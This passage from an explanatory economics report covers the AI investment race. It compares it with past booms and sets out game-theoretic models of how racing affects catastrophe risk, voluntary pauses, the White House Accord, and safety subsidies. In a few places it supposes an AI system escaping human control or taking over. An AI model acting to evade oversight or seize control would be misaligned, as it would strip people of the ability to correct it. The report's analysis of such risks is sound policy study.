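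Both publications compare AI with earlier booms, including American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s and internet companies in the late 1990s. In each case, a real breakthrough attracted more capital than its commercial returns could justify, and the collapse in investment led to a recession. The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust* quotes Rungcharoenkitkul's warning that AI is on course to outgrow all of these booms after only three years. But he measures each boom against the low point before it, so the comparison shows how fast AI investment has grown and is less useful for judging whether it is excessive.

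### What the largest companies are spending

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft, which build AI models themselves and, in most cases, also rent computing power to other developers. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays figures from the *Financial Times*, puts the quarter at $207 billion and gives each company's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. In billions of dollars:

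| | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October | Spent in third quarter | Free cash flow in third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 75.8 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | more than 50 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 35 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 | 45.2 | +18.6 |

Spending could grow further. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies will invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027. Alphabet alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Firms sign such long contracts to secure scarce chips and electricity, but the BIS worries that they will have to pay even if demand disappoints.

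If the BIS baseline applied to the four companies' plans, roughly $240 billion of this year's spending would be excessive. In the case with less elastic demand, the figure would be nearly $490 billion. These are only illustrations, because the totals include some non-AI spending and the model wasn't designed for single-year estimates.

The plans rose during the year as each company saw what the others were doing, which is to be expected in a race. But customers were also buying much more. Third-quarter revenue at Amazon's cloud business rose 39% from a year earlier, and Microsoft's Azure grew 48%. Even companies without rivals would have expanded in those conditions, so the increase alone is weak evidence of waste.

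Buntz (2026), in *The gunslinger's dilemma*, explains why a company might keep spending even if its managers suspect the industry is building too much. If everyone invests heavily, they all end up with high costs and similar products. But a company that holds back alone risks losing staff and customers and may find it hard to catch up. Managers also have their careers to think about. If they overspend along with everyone else, they can say the whole industry made the same mistake, an excuse they wouldn't have if they held back and turned out to be wrong.

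### Why the spending may be useful after all

Research usually benefits people who didn't pay for it, so companies may do too little of it. In the patent-race example, suppose the winner still collects $30 billion but the discovery is worth $60 billion to society. The second team then adds $14.4 billion of expected value for its $10 billion, so society gains if it joins. If the discovery is worth $120 billion, society would also gain from a third team, but none would enter because its chance of winning would be worth only about $9.4 billion. The same prize and costs can therefore lead to too much research, the right amount or too little, depending on how much of the discovery's value goes to people other than the winner.

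Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured how much American companies' research helped other firms' research and how much it took business from rivals between 1981 and 2001. They compared firms that worked on similar technologies with firms that sold to the same customers. The benefits outweighed the business stealing, and they estimated that society's return on research was at least twice the company's own. This is good evidence against assuming that competitive research is generally wasteful.

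The argument from spillovers is weaker for data centres than for training methods. Other developers can learn from a new training method once somebody publishes it or a researcher changes jobs, but they learn very little from another company's purchase of 100,000 chips. Some of those chips will run experiments that lead to new methods, and the rest will serve customers. The argument applies only to the experiments whose results reach other developers.

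Competition can also lower prices for customers. AI World's *The real cost of AI* (2026) attributes the steep fall in the price of advanced AI during 2025 to close rivalry. It cites work by Aghion and colleagues on British firms, which found that innovation rises with competition up to a point and then falls. Closely matched rivals have the most reason to keep trying. Better chips and algorithms could also explain much of the fall in prices, though competition may have helped produce those too.

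A price cut can benefit society as a whole as well as move money from developers to customers. Suppose developers sell a billion units of AI work at $10 each, with running costs of $4 per unit. Competition then lowers the price to $6 and doubles sales. Existing customers save $4 billion, which the developers lose. But the extra billion units are worth about $8 each to the people who buy them and cost only $4 each to supply, so society gains about $4 billion. If the same competition also led to $3 billion of duplicated chips, society would still gain about $1 billion.

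### What is left when the race ends

Unwise investments can still produce something useful. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) describes the economist Carlota Perez's view that financial bubbles often pay for the infrastructure a new technology needs, such as railways and electricity grids. Takshashila's report also considers whether AI could be a "productive bubble".

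AI equipment may not last long enough to be useful after an investment bust. Railways and fibre-optic cables stayed useful for decades after their investors had lost money, but more than half of AI investment goes on servers and chips that soon become obsolete, according to The Nightly's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets*. In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) doubt that old AI chips would help newcomers the way telecom networks did after the crash of 2001, when new companies bought them up cheaply.

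Estimates of how long the chips last differ widely. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* reports technical estimates of one to three years, while Buntz describes companies writing chips off over six years. Suppose the industry spends $100 billion, half on chips and half on buildings and power supplies that last 20 years, and the race ends after two years. If everything loses value at a steady rate, the buildings and power supplies are then worth $45 billion. The chips are worth about $33 billion if they last six years, $17 billion if they last three, and nothing if they last two or less.

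In Buntz's most optimistic case, older chips stay useful for longer because they move from training new models to serving customers, and then to cheaper bulk work. That requires enough demand for the work. Even if demand eventually arrives, a $10 billion building that stands empty for three years costs its owner about $2.6 billion in interest at 8% a year.

### How to tell waste from useful investment

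To find the waste, one would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if developers had spent less. Company accounts can't provide that comparison. Amazon's negative cash flow might come from buildings that will serve customers for years, and a company with healthy profits might be earning them by taking business from others.

One way to assess waste is to measure where new revenue comes from. If a developer's new data centre mostly attracts customers who would have bought an equally good service elsewhere at the same price, most of its revenue is business stealing. If those customers would otherwise have gone without or paid more, the investment has benefited them. Developers know a fair amount about which customers switch and why, but they have little reason to publish it.

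The value of speed is harder to estimate because nobody can observe when a product would have appeared with less competition. Suppose competition leads developers to duplicate $20 billion of work, and as a result a product worth $100 billion a year to society arrives three months earlier. The earlier start is worth $25 billion, which is more than the duplication cost. If the product arrives only one month earlier, the gain is about $8 billion and the duplication wastes about $12 billion.

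Researchers would also need to know how soon other developers can use a new method, and what share of computing power goes into finding such methods. The rental price of older chips would show whether they still do valuable work. Rental prices that stayed high for five or six years would undermine much of the case that AI chips have no lasting value.

Construction delays might provide some of the missing evidence. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity, not because it wanted less. If researchers knew what the affected customers did in the meantime, they could estimate how much of that capacity would have served new demand and how much would only have kept customers from going to Amazon or Google.

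## How does a race change what developers do about safety?

A race can make AI more dangerous as well as waste capital, because a rival may overtake a developer that takes time to make its model safe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this formally in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), where developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. They have less reason to be careful when finishing first is worth more. Each developer in that model decides only once, so none can respond when a rival slows down. Economists published several more models in 2026, with conflicting results on whether developers slow down when the danger grows.

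### Three developers and a dangerous period

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers going through a "takeoff period". It starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest.

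The catastrophe in the model is a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI. If it happens at one developer, all three lose everything they stood to gain. The danger comes partly from training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet and partly from having capable models in use. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Going slower gives researchers time to learn more before each stage, but it also means spending more months at each one. In Gan's main case, the extra knowledge matters more than the extra months.

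Developers still have reason to hurry, because they prefer to be paid sooner and because arriving early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize. The prize works like the contest in the previous section, except that the odds depend on how many months ahead a developer is. A one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of both its rivals would win 55% of the time.

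### When is another month of delay worth it?

Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a 75% chance. V is the amount by which H falls if every developer arrives a month later. If V is 0.01, the month raises the chance of survival by about a hundredth, for example from 25% to 25.25%.

Under a common rule, meaning one limit that binds every developer, they all arrive together and nobody's odds of winning change. The group gains V from the extra safety and loses r, the monthly discount rate, by waiting for its money. It accepts the delay if

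V ≥ r

Now suppose that N equal developers decide separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize. If one of them delays by a month, the hazard falls by only V/N, because the others carry on as before. The developer still loses r, so it accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r, which means

V ≥ Nr

The delay also protects its rivals' profits, but the developer ignores that benefit. In a race, it has to consider its chance of winning as well. That chance is 1/N when all are level, and a month's delay lowers it by κ(N − 1)/N², where κ measures how much a head start counts. If the prize makes up a share π of everything the industry stands to gain, the developer loses κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected payoff. Adding this to r and multiplying by N gives the condition for a race:

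V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. A month's delay is then worth accepting if V is at least 0.25% under a common rule, 0.75% without a prize for speed, and 8.3% in a race. A racing developer that waits a month loses 2.75% of its expected payoff, nearly all of it because its odds of winning fall. It gets only a third of the safety benefit that a delay by all three developers would bring, so the full benefit must be at least three times its loss.

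The common rule in this model maximizes the three developers' combined payoff, so it aims for the industry optimum. The social optimum could be a faster pace, because slower development makes customers wait longer for better models, or a slower pace, because a catastrophe could kill members of the public.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan then calculates how fast developers would go in each case:

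| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
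| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The first row is an assumption. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strongly the market would have to reward a head start for developers to race this fast, not whether they would. Gan presents all the figures as a scenario, not as estimates of real risk.

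The common rule almost stops research, yet the period lasts less than four times as long because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do. Over 69 months it would grow nearly 3,000-fold, and 0.06% of the final amount would be more than a developer's entire computing power at the start. It is hard to see who would pay for that growth while models barely improved. With slower growth, such a low research share would make the period much longer.

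Adding developers makes each of them race harder, because a head start can take the prize from more rivals. The V needed for a developer to accept a month's delay rises from 5% with two developers to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. This assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each one adds its own fixed hazard, developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's examples, which have up to five developers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that splitting an industry's resources among more developers shifts spending toward speed.

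### How much of the risk comes from the prize?

Two things make the race more dangerous than the common rule. Speed helps a developer win the prize, and each developer ignores the danger its research creates for its rivals. Gan calculates the risk with each of these removed. The table gives the probability of catastrophe, with the V needed to accept another month of delay in brackets:

| | Speed helps win the prize | Speed doesn't help |
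|---|---|---|
| Each developer counts a third of the hazard it adds | 75% (8.3%) | 12% (0.75%) |
| Each developer counts all of the hazard it adds | 33% (2.75%) | 6% (0.25%) |

If the prize for speed is removed first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference between the race and the common rule. If developers first start to count all of the hazard they add, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize then accounts for only the remaining 39% of the difference. Averaged over the two orders, removing the prize accounts for 65% of the difference.

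The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. The prize multiplies the required V by 11 in either row of the table, and ignoring rivals triples it in either column. A policy that dealt with only one cause would therefore get much of the credit for a reduction that depends on both.

The prize also matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan refits the model to a 25% chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race, the prize accounts for 69% or 20% of the difference, depending on the order, and 44% on average. Below about 12%, the prize isn't needed to explain the race, because developers would spend more than half their computing power on research even without it. The survey medians that Jones cites, 5% and 10%, are below that threshold, but Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than such general estimates.

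### Better safety research and faster racing

In the model, developers respond to better safety research by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But another month of delay would then remove less risk, so they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. In the cases Gan tests with more productive safety research, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit.

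Most of the benefit remains even after developers speed up. Doubling the productivity of safety research cuts the risk from 75% to 44%, compared with 32% if developers had not sped up.

Gan also considers what happens if every developer has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety. Racing developers then put the other 75% into capability research and stop serving customers. The risk falls to 54%, or to 4% if a common rule also limits their speed. A weakness of the model is that developers get no income from customers during the takeoff period. Real developers need that income to buy chips, so they couldn't race quite so hard.

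The model also doesn't let developers choose their safety spending. If it did, they would move computing power from customers to safety, because serving customers earns them nothing. Gan's results are therefore about speed and can't show whether a race makes developers cut their safety work, as Armstrong and his colleagues feared.

### When only one developer slows down

Suppose one of the three developers adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06% by itself. Its rivals slow down somewhat, and the risk falls to 57%. Gan compares this and two milder cases with a rule that binds all three:

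| Research share of the developer that slows down | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one slows down | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One developer acting alone achieves only 27% to 30% of the reduction in risk that the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. Much of the shortfall is arithmetic, because if the rivals hadn't reacted, two-thirds of the original hazard would have remained and the risk would still have been about 61%. Measured by cumulative hazard, the developer that nearly stops achieves about 40% of what the common rule does, which is more than its one-third share. Its restraint still raises the chance of survival from 25% to 43%.

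Rivals could also respond by speeding up. When one developer falls behind, the others become more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down, but they may also gain more than before from a small head start. Which effect is stronger depends on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving developer gets. In Gan's main case, the two effects balance exactly for small changes, so the helpful reaction in the table may not occur in other cases.

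In this model, a voluntary promise by all three developers to keep to the agreed speed would fail, because each would gain by breaking it. At that speed, another month of delay is worth only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% a racing developer requires.

If developers all published their capability findings immediately, they would slow down to the same speed as under the common rule, even without the rule. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would move the whole industry forward, so each would bear all the extra hazard it caused. In practice, developers publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also leaves out the danger of outsiders misusing the findings.

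### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and signs of misalignment, and an internal team should make sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should check it again, and an independent board committee should oversee the process.

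The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Some large companies also didn't join. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

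Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each developer still gains as much by getting ahead. The audits could reduce risk if they led to more or better safety research, but developers would cancel part of that benefit by racing faster. A law that required all four layers would still let each developer choose its own speed.

This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption in Gan's model that safety checks never delay anything. A real auditor might find a fault that takes a developer two months to fix. If every developer faced similar audits, the delays would work a little like a weak common rule. Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't measure how well the audits work.

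### Why a developer might deploy at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about two rivals, which could be companies or countries. Each can deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to mean AI that can do any mental task a human can. If the first system is safe, whoever deployed it takes the whole prize. If it isn't, both sides suffer the same catastrophe. Their expected payoffs are

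deploying first: q × W − (1 − q) × D − I

coming second: −(1 − q) × D

where q is the chance that the system is safe, W is what it is worth, D is each side's loss in a catastrophe and I is the cost of deployment. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Deploying first is better whenever q × W is greater than I, however large D is.

In a hypothetical example, the system is worth $400 billion and costs $100 billion to deploy. It has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each side $2 trillion. The side that deploys first can expect to lose $180 billion and the other side $400 billion, so both try to be first. If a catastrophe would cost each side $4 trillion, the expected losses rise to $580 billion and $800 billion, and going first still reduces a side's expected loss by $220 billion.

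Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example with a $2 trillion catastrophe, a rival deploys once the system is worth $125 billion, although the rival would break even only if it were worth $625 billion. With a $4 trillion catastrophe, the break-even value rises to $1,125 billion, but the rival still deploys at $125 billion.

A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only 70%. If a catastrophe would cost it $2 trillion, coming second carries an expected loss of $600 billion. Being first is then worth $420 billion more than coming second, compared with $220 billion if it thought both systems had an 80% chance of being safe. A larger possible catastrophe makes such a developer hurry more, because it has more to fear from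 its rival's system.

Tan also argues that a serious but survivable accident wouldn't slow the race, because developers would only learn that D is larger than they thought. But they might also conclude that their systems are less likely to be safe. If both sides lowered q from 80% to 20%, the expected prize in Tan's model would fall to $80 billion, less than the cost of deployment, so neither would gain by deploying first.

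Tan's result depends on what a developer expects its rival to do if it waits. In setting the payoff for coming second, he assumes that the rival deploys anyway. If both held back in the example, neither would lose anything yet, and Tan assumes that further research makes systems safer over time. He contrasts his model with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who find that rivals can sustain mutual restraint if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the benefit of being first. Tan replies that they describe the choice before a race begins, whereas his model starts with the race under way. Some races may fit that description, but starting there means he has assumed much of the pessimism in his conclusion.

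### How far do developers go before they stop?

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who watch each other and decide when to stop developing a technology for good. Pushing the technology further increases the danger of a disaster that ends everyone's profits. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning money from what they have built.

Suppose another month of development would raise a developer's profits by 3% through better products and by a further 5% through customers taken from a rival that had stopped. The developer continues as long as the chance of disaster that month is below 8%. If it couldn't take customers, it would stop once the chance reached 3%. Between 3% and 8%, both developers would be better off if they stopped together, because neither gains customers when both continue, but each still wants to continue if the other stops.

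Above 8%, a developer prefers to stop if its rival does too. If developers can see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes past this point. One can safely stop because the other will notice and has no reason to continue alone. One may also drop out earlier, while the other continues alone for a while. Greater danger shortens the race because developers reach the stopping point sooner.

Fudenberg and Koh quote the heads of two developers who said in January 2026 that they would like a joint pause. Asked whether he would support one if every competitor paused, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis answered, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers would make sense on either side of the 8% point. A pause needs enforcement below that point because each developer would want to cheat, while above it, being able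 to see that the others have stopped could be enough.

Stopping is harder for a developer when its rival is slow to find out. The developer loses ground until the rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the news is slow enough, the two may race until disaster strikes. In one worked example, this can happen only if the news takes on average more than 15 times as long to arrive as the disaster.

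Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. In a version of the same example where news takes twice as long to arrive as a disaster, their formulas imply that developers always race to disaster if each thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is rational. If each puts that chance at 50%, two rational developers would both fail to stop at most about 4% of the time. These reassuring figures come from an example in which racing is extremely dangerous, which makes stopping very attractive.

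Faster news about whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help when trust is low. It lets a developer keep going until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait for that proof, neither stops. Even faster news can solve this problem by making it safe to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that developers can't restart once they stop. If they can resume work later, threats to do so might keep a race going or help both sides stop early.

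### Why the models disagree about danger

The models' conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how much danger a developer can remove by waiting. In Tan's model, waiting removes none, because the developer's rival deploys anyway. In Gan's model, a developer controls a third of the hazard, so for the same prize it races more slowly when AI is more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer can end all the danger by stopping, if its rival sees this and stops too.

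This also explains why the two models differ about voluntary restraint. In Gan's model, developers choose one speed for the whole period, so they can't agree to slow down and then punish anyone who breaks the agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can respond to each other, which makes mutual restraint possible without a law once the danger is high enough. Real developers can respond too, but they may find it hard to tell whether a rival has stopped or is secretly training an AI model.

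Greater danger might even prolong a race if the risk remains after developers stop, for example because dangerous models are already in use. Fudenberg and Koh show that a developer then compares its extra profit with the increase in risk divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing risk. The added risk matters less when the existing risk is high, because the developer is already likely to lose everything. Suppose another year of development would raise its profits by 8% and the yearly risk of disaster by one percentage point, and the discount rate is 5%. If the existing risk is 5% a year, the developer stops, because 1/(5 + 5) is 10%, which is more than the 8% gain. If the existing risk is 15%, it continues, because 1/(5 + 15) is only 5%.

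Whether warnings about danger would slow real developers therefore depends partly on how much of the risk would disappear if they stopped training stronger models. Gan assumes that, at full speed, half of the risk comes from this training and half from the models' use. If use accounted for more than about 79% of the risk, his model could not explain why racing developers would spend half their computing power on research.

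## Do subsidies to developers make AI safer, and who should get them?

A developer in a race has strong reasons to spend its money on speed, so a government or charity might offer to pay for some of its safety work. But money and computing power are what economists call fungible, meaning they can serve either purpose. The same chips can test a model for dangerous behaviour one week and train a stronger model the next. A funder who overlooks this may end up paying for faster development instead of safety.

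Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety and $900 million on making its models more capable. A charity gives it $50 million on condition that all of it goes to safety. The developer can use the grant to pay for half of its existing safety work and move $50 million of its own money to capability research. If it instead treats the grant like any other income and keeps safety at 10% of its spending, safety spending rises by only $5 million. In either case, its accounts will show that the whole grant went to safety.

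A $150 million grant with the same condition would have to raise safety spending by at least $50 million, because the developer can't withdraw more than the $100 million it was already spending. Alternatively, the charity could pay half the cost of the developer's safety work. That would make safety cheaper relative to speed, giving the developer a reason to buy more of it. Tax credits for safety research work the same way, but they also give developers a reason to label as much of their work as possible "safety".

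Governments already subsidise AI computing, but usually not for safety. Beijing gives companies that run large AI models 100 million RMB a year towards computing, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). The European Union's AI Factories offer access to supercomputers, and in 2024 Japan funded projects that expanded the computing available to AI developers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites both examples and examines who benefits when a government subsidises the use of a model. The developer can respond by raising its licence fee or making the model harder to adapt, so it may keep some of the money meant for its customers.

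Even a grant that doesn't end up supporting capability research may achieve little. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that some progress on safety happens without computing power set aside for it. If most progress happens this way, adding computing power for safety helps relatively little. Developers may also respond to safer AI by racing faster, as they do in Gan's model.

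### Performance, safety and the price of compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled what developers do when somebody changes the price of computing power, or compute. Each developer buys some compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its performance is

p = B × X_p^β

where X_p is the compute it spends on performance, B is how productive it is, and β is how fast performance grows with compute. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance. Its safety is

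s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

where X_s is the compute it spends on safety, and A and α play the same parts as B and β. Safety is measured in odds, so an s of 19 means the odds are 19 to 1 that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, or 95%.

The last term represents the safety tax. If θ is 0.5, doubling a model's performance cuts its safety odds by 29% unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is 1.5, it cuts them by 65%. If θ were negative, better models would also be safer. Jensen and colleagues suggest this might happen with self-driving cars, because few people would buy one that drove well but crashed.

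A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's performance added together, as in Tullock's contest. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. Each developer's expected payoff is

σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (X_s + X_p)

where σ is the chance that no disaster happens, d is what a disaster would cost the developer, and r is the price of compute. This is the version in which every developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. To find σ, you multiply the developers' chances of being safe. If one has a 95% chance and the other 80%, σ is 76%.

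In the other version, only the winner can cause a disaster, so σ is an average weighted by each developer's chance of winning. If these two developers are equally likely to win, σ is 87.5%. If the more careful one wins 90% of the time, σ rises to 93.5%. Helping a careful developer to win is more attractive in this version because the careless one can't cause a disaster if it loses.

Both versions could apply to AI. A developer in fifth place can still release a model that helps someone make a weapon, but perhaps only the leader could lose control of a system powerful enough to take over. A funder worried about both risks would have to consider how its money affects each.

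### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

Putting the performance formula into the safety formula gives

s = A × B^(−θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ)

If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its safety odds change by a factor of

2^(α − θβ)

With α and β both at 0.5, this is about 1.19 when θ is 0.5, so the developer becomes safer. When θ is 1.5, it is about 0.84, so the developer becomes less safe even though it buys twice as much safety compute, because its models have become harder to control. To keep its odds the same after doubling performance compute, it would need 2.8 times as much safety compute.

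Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. Developers can split their compute differently when its price changes, but this doesn't reverse the result.

The table applies their formulas to two identical developers with independent risks. Without a subsidy, each has a 95% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each of them as much as the prize is worth. The figures are the chance that at least one causes a disaster:

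| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| All compute at half price | 8.8% | 10.5% |
| Only safety compute at half price | 7.9% | 8.3% |

When θ is 1.5 and all compute is half price, the developers shift towards safety. They buy 114% more safety compute and 85% more performance compute, but the risk still rises. If the discount covers only safety compute, they buy 72% more of it. They also buy 14% more performance compute, since they can now afford to race a bit harder, but the risk falls.

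At least in this example, a discount for safety alone reduces the risk in both columns, so the funder doesn't need to know θ to know that the discount will help. But the funder has to be able to tell the two kinds of compute apart, and training a model to follow instructions more reliably could count as either.

Governments could also raise the price of compute by taxing it. Doubling the price would lower the risk to 9.0% in the right-hand column but raise it in the left-hand one. Nobody has measured θ for catastrophic risks. Jensen and colleagues think a substantial trade-off between performance and safety is probably more likely than a small one. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved in similar ways as they grew. This is some evidence that safety can keep up with performance, but it concerns rude or harmful answers from models that are now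 very old.

### Why a huge subsidy can work where a small one fails

Jensen and colleagues also consider giving the discount to only one developer. They find that a large enough discount can make the chance of a disaster as low as the funder wants. The subsidised developer gets so far ahead that its rival can barely compete, which frees it to use its discounted compute for safety. A smaller discount may only help the developer race against its rival.

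Here is what happens in the example with a θ of 1.5 when only one of the two developers gets a discount:

| Price the favoured developer pays | Its chance of winning | Chance of a disaster | Cost to the funder, in prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 50% | 9.8% | 0 |
| A half | 57% | 10.0% | 0.09 |
| A tenth | 72% | 9.6% | 0.65 |
| A hundredth | 85% | 7.5% | 4.2 |
| A thousandth | 92% | 5.2% | 25 |

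The half-price discount does slight harm, and the 90% discount hardly helps. The 99% discount works, but if the prize is worth $90 billion, it costs the funder about $380 billion, most of it for safety compute with diminishing returns. That is worthwhile only if avoiding a disaster is worth about $17 trillion. Halving the price of safety compute for both developers would cost about $5 billion and achieve almost two-thirds as much as the 99% discount.

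These costs depend on the numbers chosen for the example. If safety improved faster with compute, a large subsidy would be better value, but the compute would still be a resource cost, not a transfer.

The result also assumes that developers want performance only because it helps them win. A developer that wants more powerful AI even without a rival, perhaps because customers would pay more for it, would still care about performance once it was safely ahead. Jensen and colleagues accept that the claim is not strictly true in that case. Paying one company to become unbeatable would also be an obvious political problem for a government.

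### The better engineer or the weaker rival?

Most funders can't afford to end the competition, so they have to decide which developer to help. Suppose one developer is more productive, meaning it gets more performance from the same compute. A discount widens the gap if it goes to the leader and narrows it if it goes to the weaker developer.

Jensen and colleagues find that when every developer can cause a disaster, whether it is better to help the leader or the weaker developer depends on θ. If θ is low, both are willing to spend on safety. Helping the leader then does harm by pushing the weaker one to cut corners to keep up, so it is better to help the weaker one. If θ is high, both are reluctant to spend on safety because it reduces their performance so much. It is then better to help the leader, because a bigger lead takes some pressure off it, whereas the weaker developer would still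 be tempted to cut corners even with the discount.

If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidize the more productive developer whenever θ is above −1. This range includes every case in which better performance makes safety harder, and some in which it makes safety a little easier.

Even the better recipient should not always get a subsidy. In an illustration where one developer is twice as productive and the discount is 50%, the safest policy at high values of θ is to subsidise nobody. Subsidising the leader is the second safest, and becomes the safest only when θ is somewhat lower.

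### Should the money go to the developer that worries most?

Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the developer that takes the danger most seriously can be a mistake, depending on what that developer is worried about.

In the first case, developers disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. One developer, the realist, knows the true value of A. The other, the optimist, thinks A is higher, so it expects a little safety spending to achieve a lot. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the optimist is optimistic enough, the funder should help the realist, because a developer that thinks safety is trivially easy won't spend much of a subsidy on it. When the disagreement is milder, helping the optimist is sometimes safer. The rule of helping the realist also fails if every developer can cause a disaster, because the optimist remains dangerous after it has lost.

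In an appendix, they suppose instead that the developers agree about how to make AI safe, but one expects to lose more in a disaster. Here it is often better to subsidise the less worried developer. The next table gives an example with a θ of 0.5. A disaster would cost the less worried developer as much as the prize is worth and the more worried one twice as much, and every subsidy is a half-price discount on all compute:

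| | Risk from the less worried developer | Risk from the more worried developer | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 5.0% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Subsidy to the more worried developer | 5.1% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Subsidy to the less worried developer | 4.4% | 4.2% | 8.4% |

Discounted compute does more good when it goes to the less worried developer, because that developer has more risk left to remove. The less worried developer also reacts worse when its rival gets the discount, because it is quicker to give up safety to compete. The more worried developer hardly changes its behaviour when its rival gets help.

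The difference is small here, and it can go the other way. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a blog post that works through the same model, finds exceptions when the more worried developer is also more productive and θ is in a middle range, and when the worried developer is worse at safety work and θ is low. The post suggests that the main result may come from letting losing developers cause disasters. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a developer that knows it can't win stops competing, so giving a careful developer an advantage might remove the danger from its rival.

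The appendix result would be awkward to use as a policy even if it were correct, because if funders paid developers for being unconcerned about disasters, developers would have a reason to appear unconcerned.

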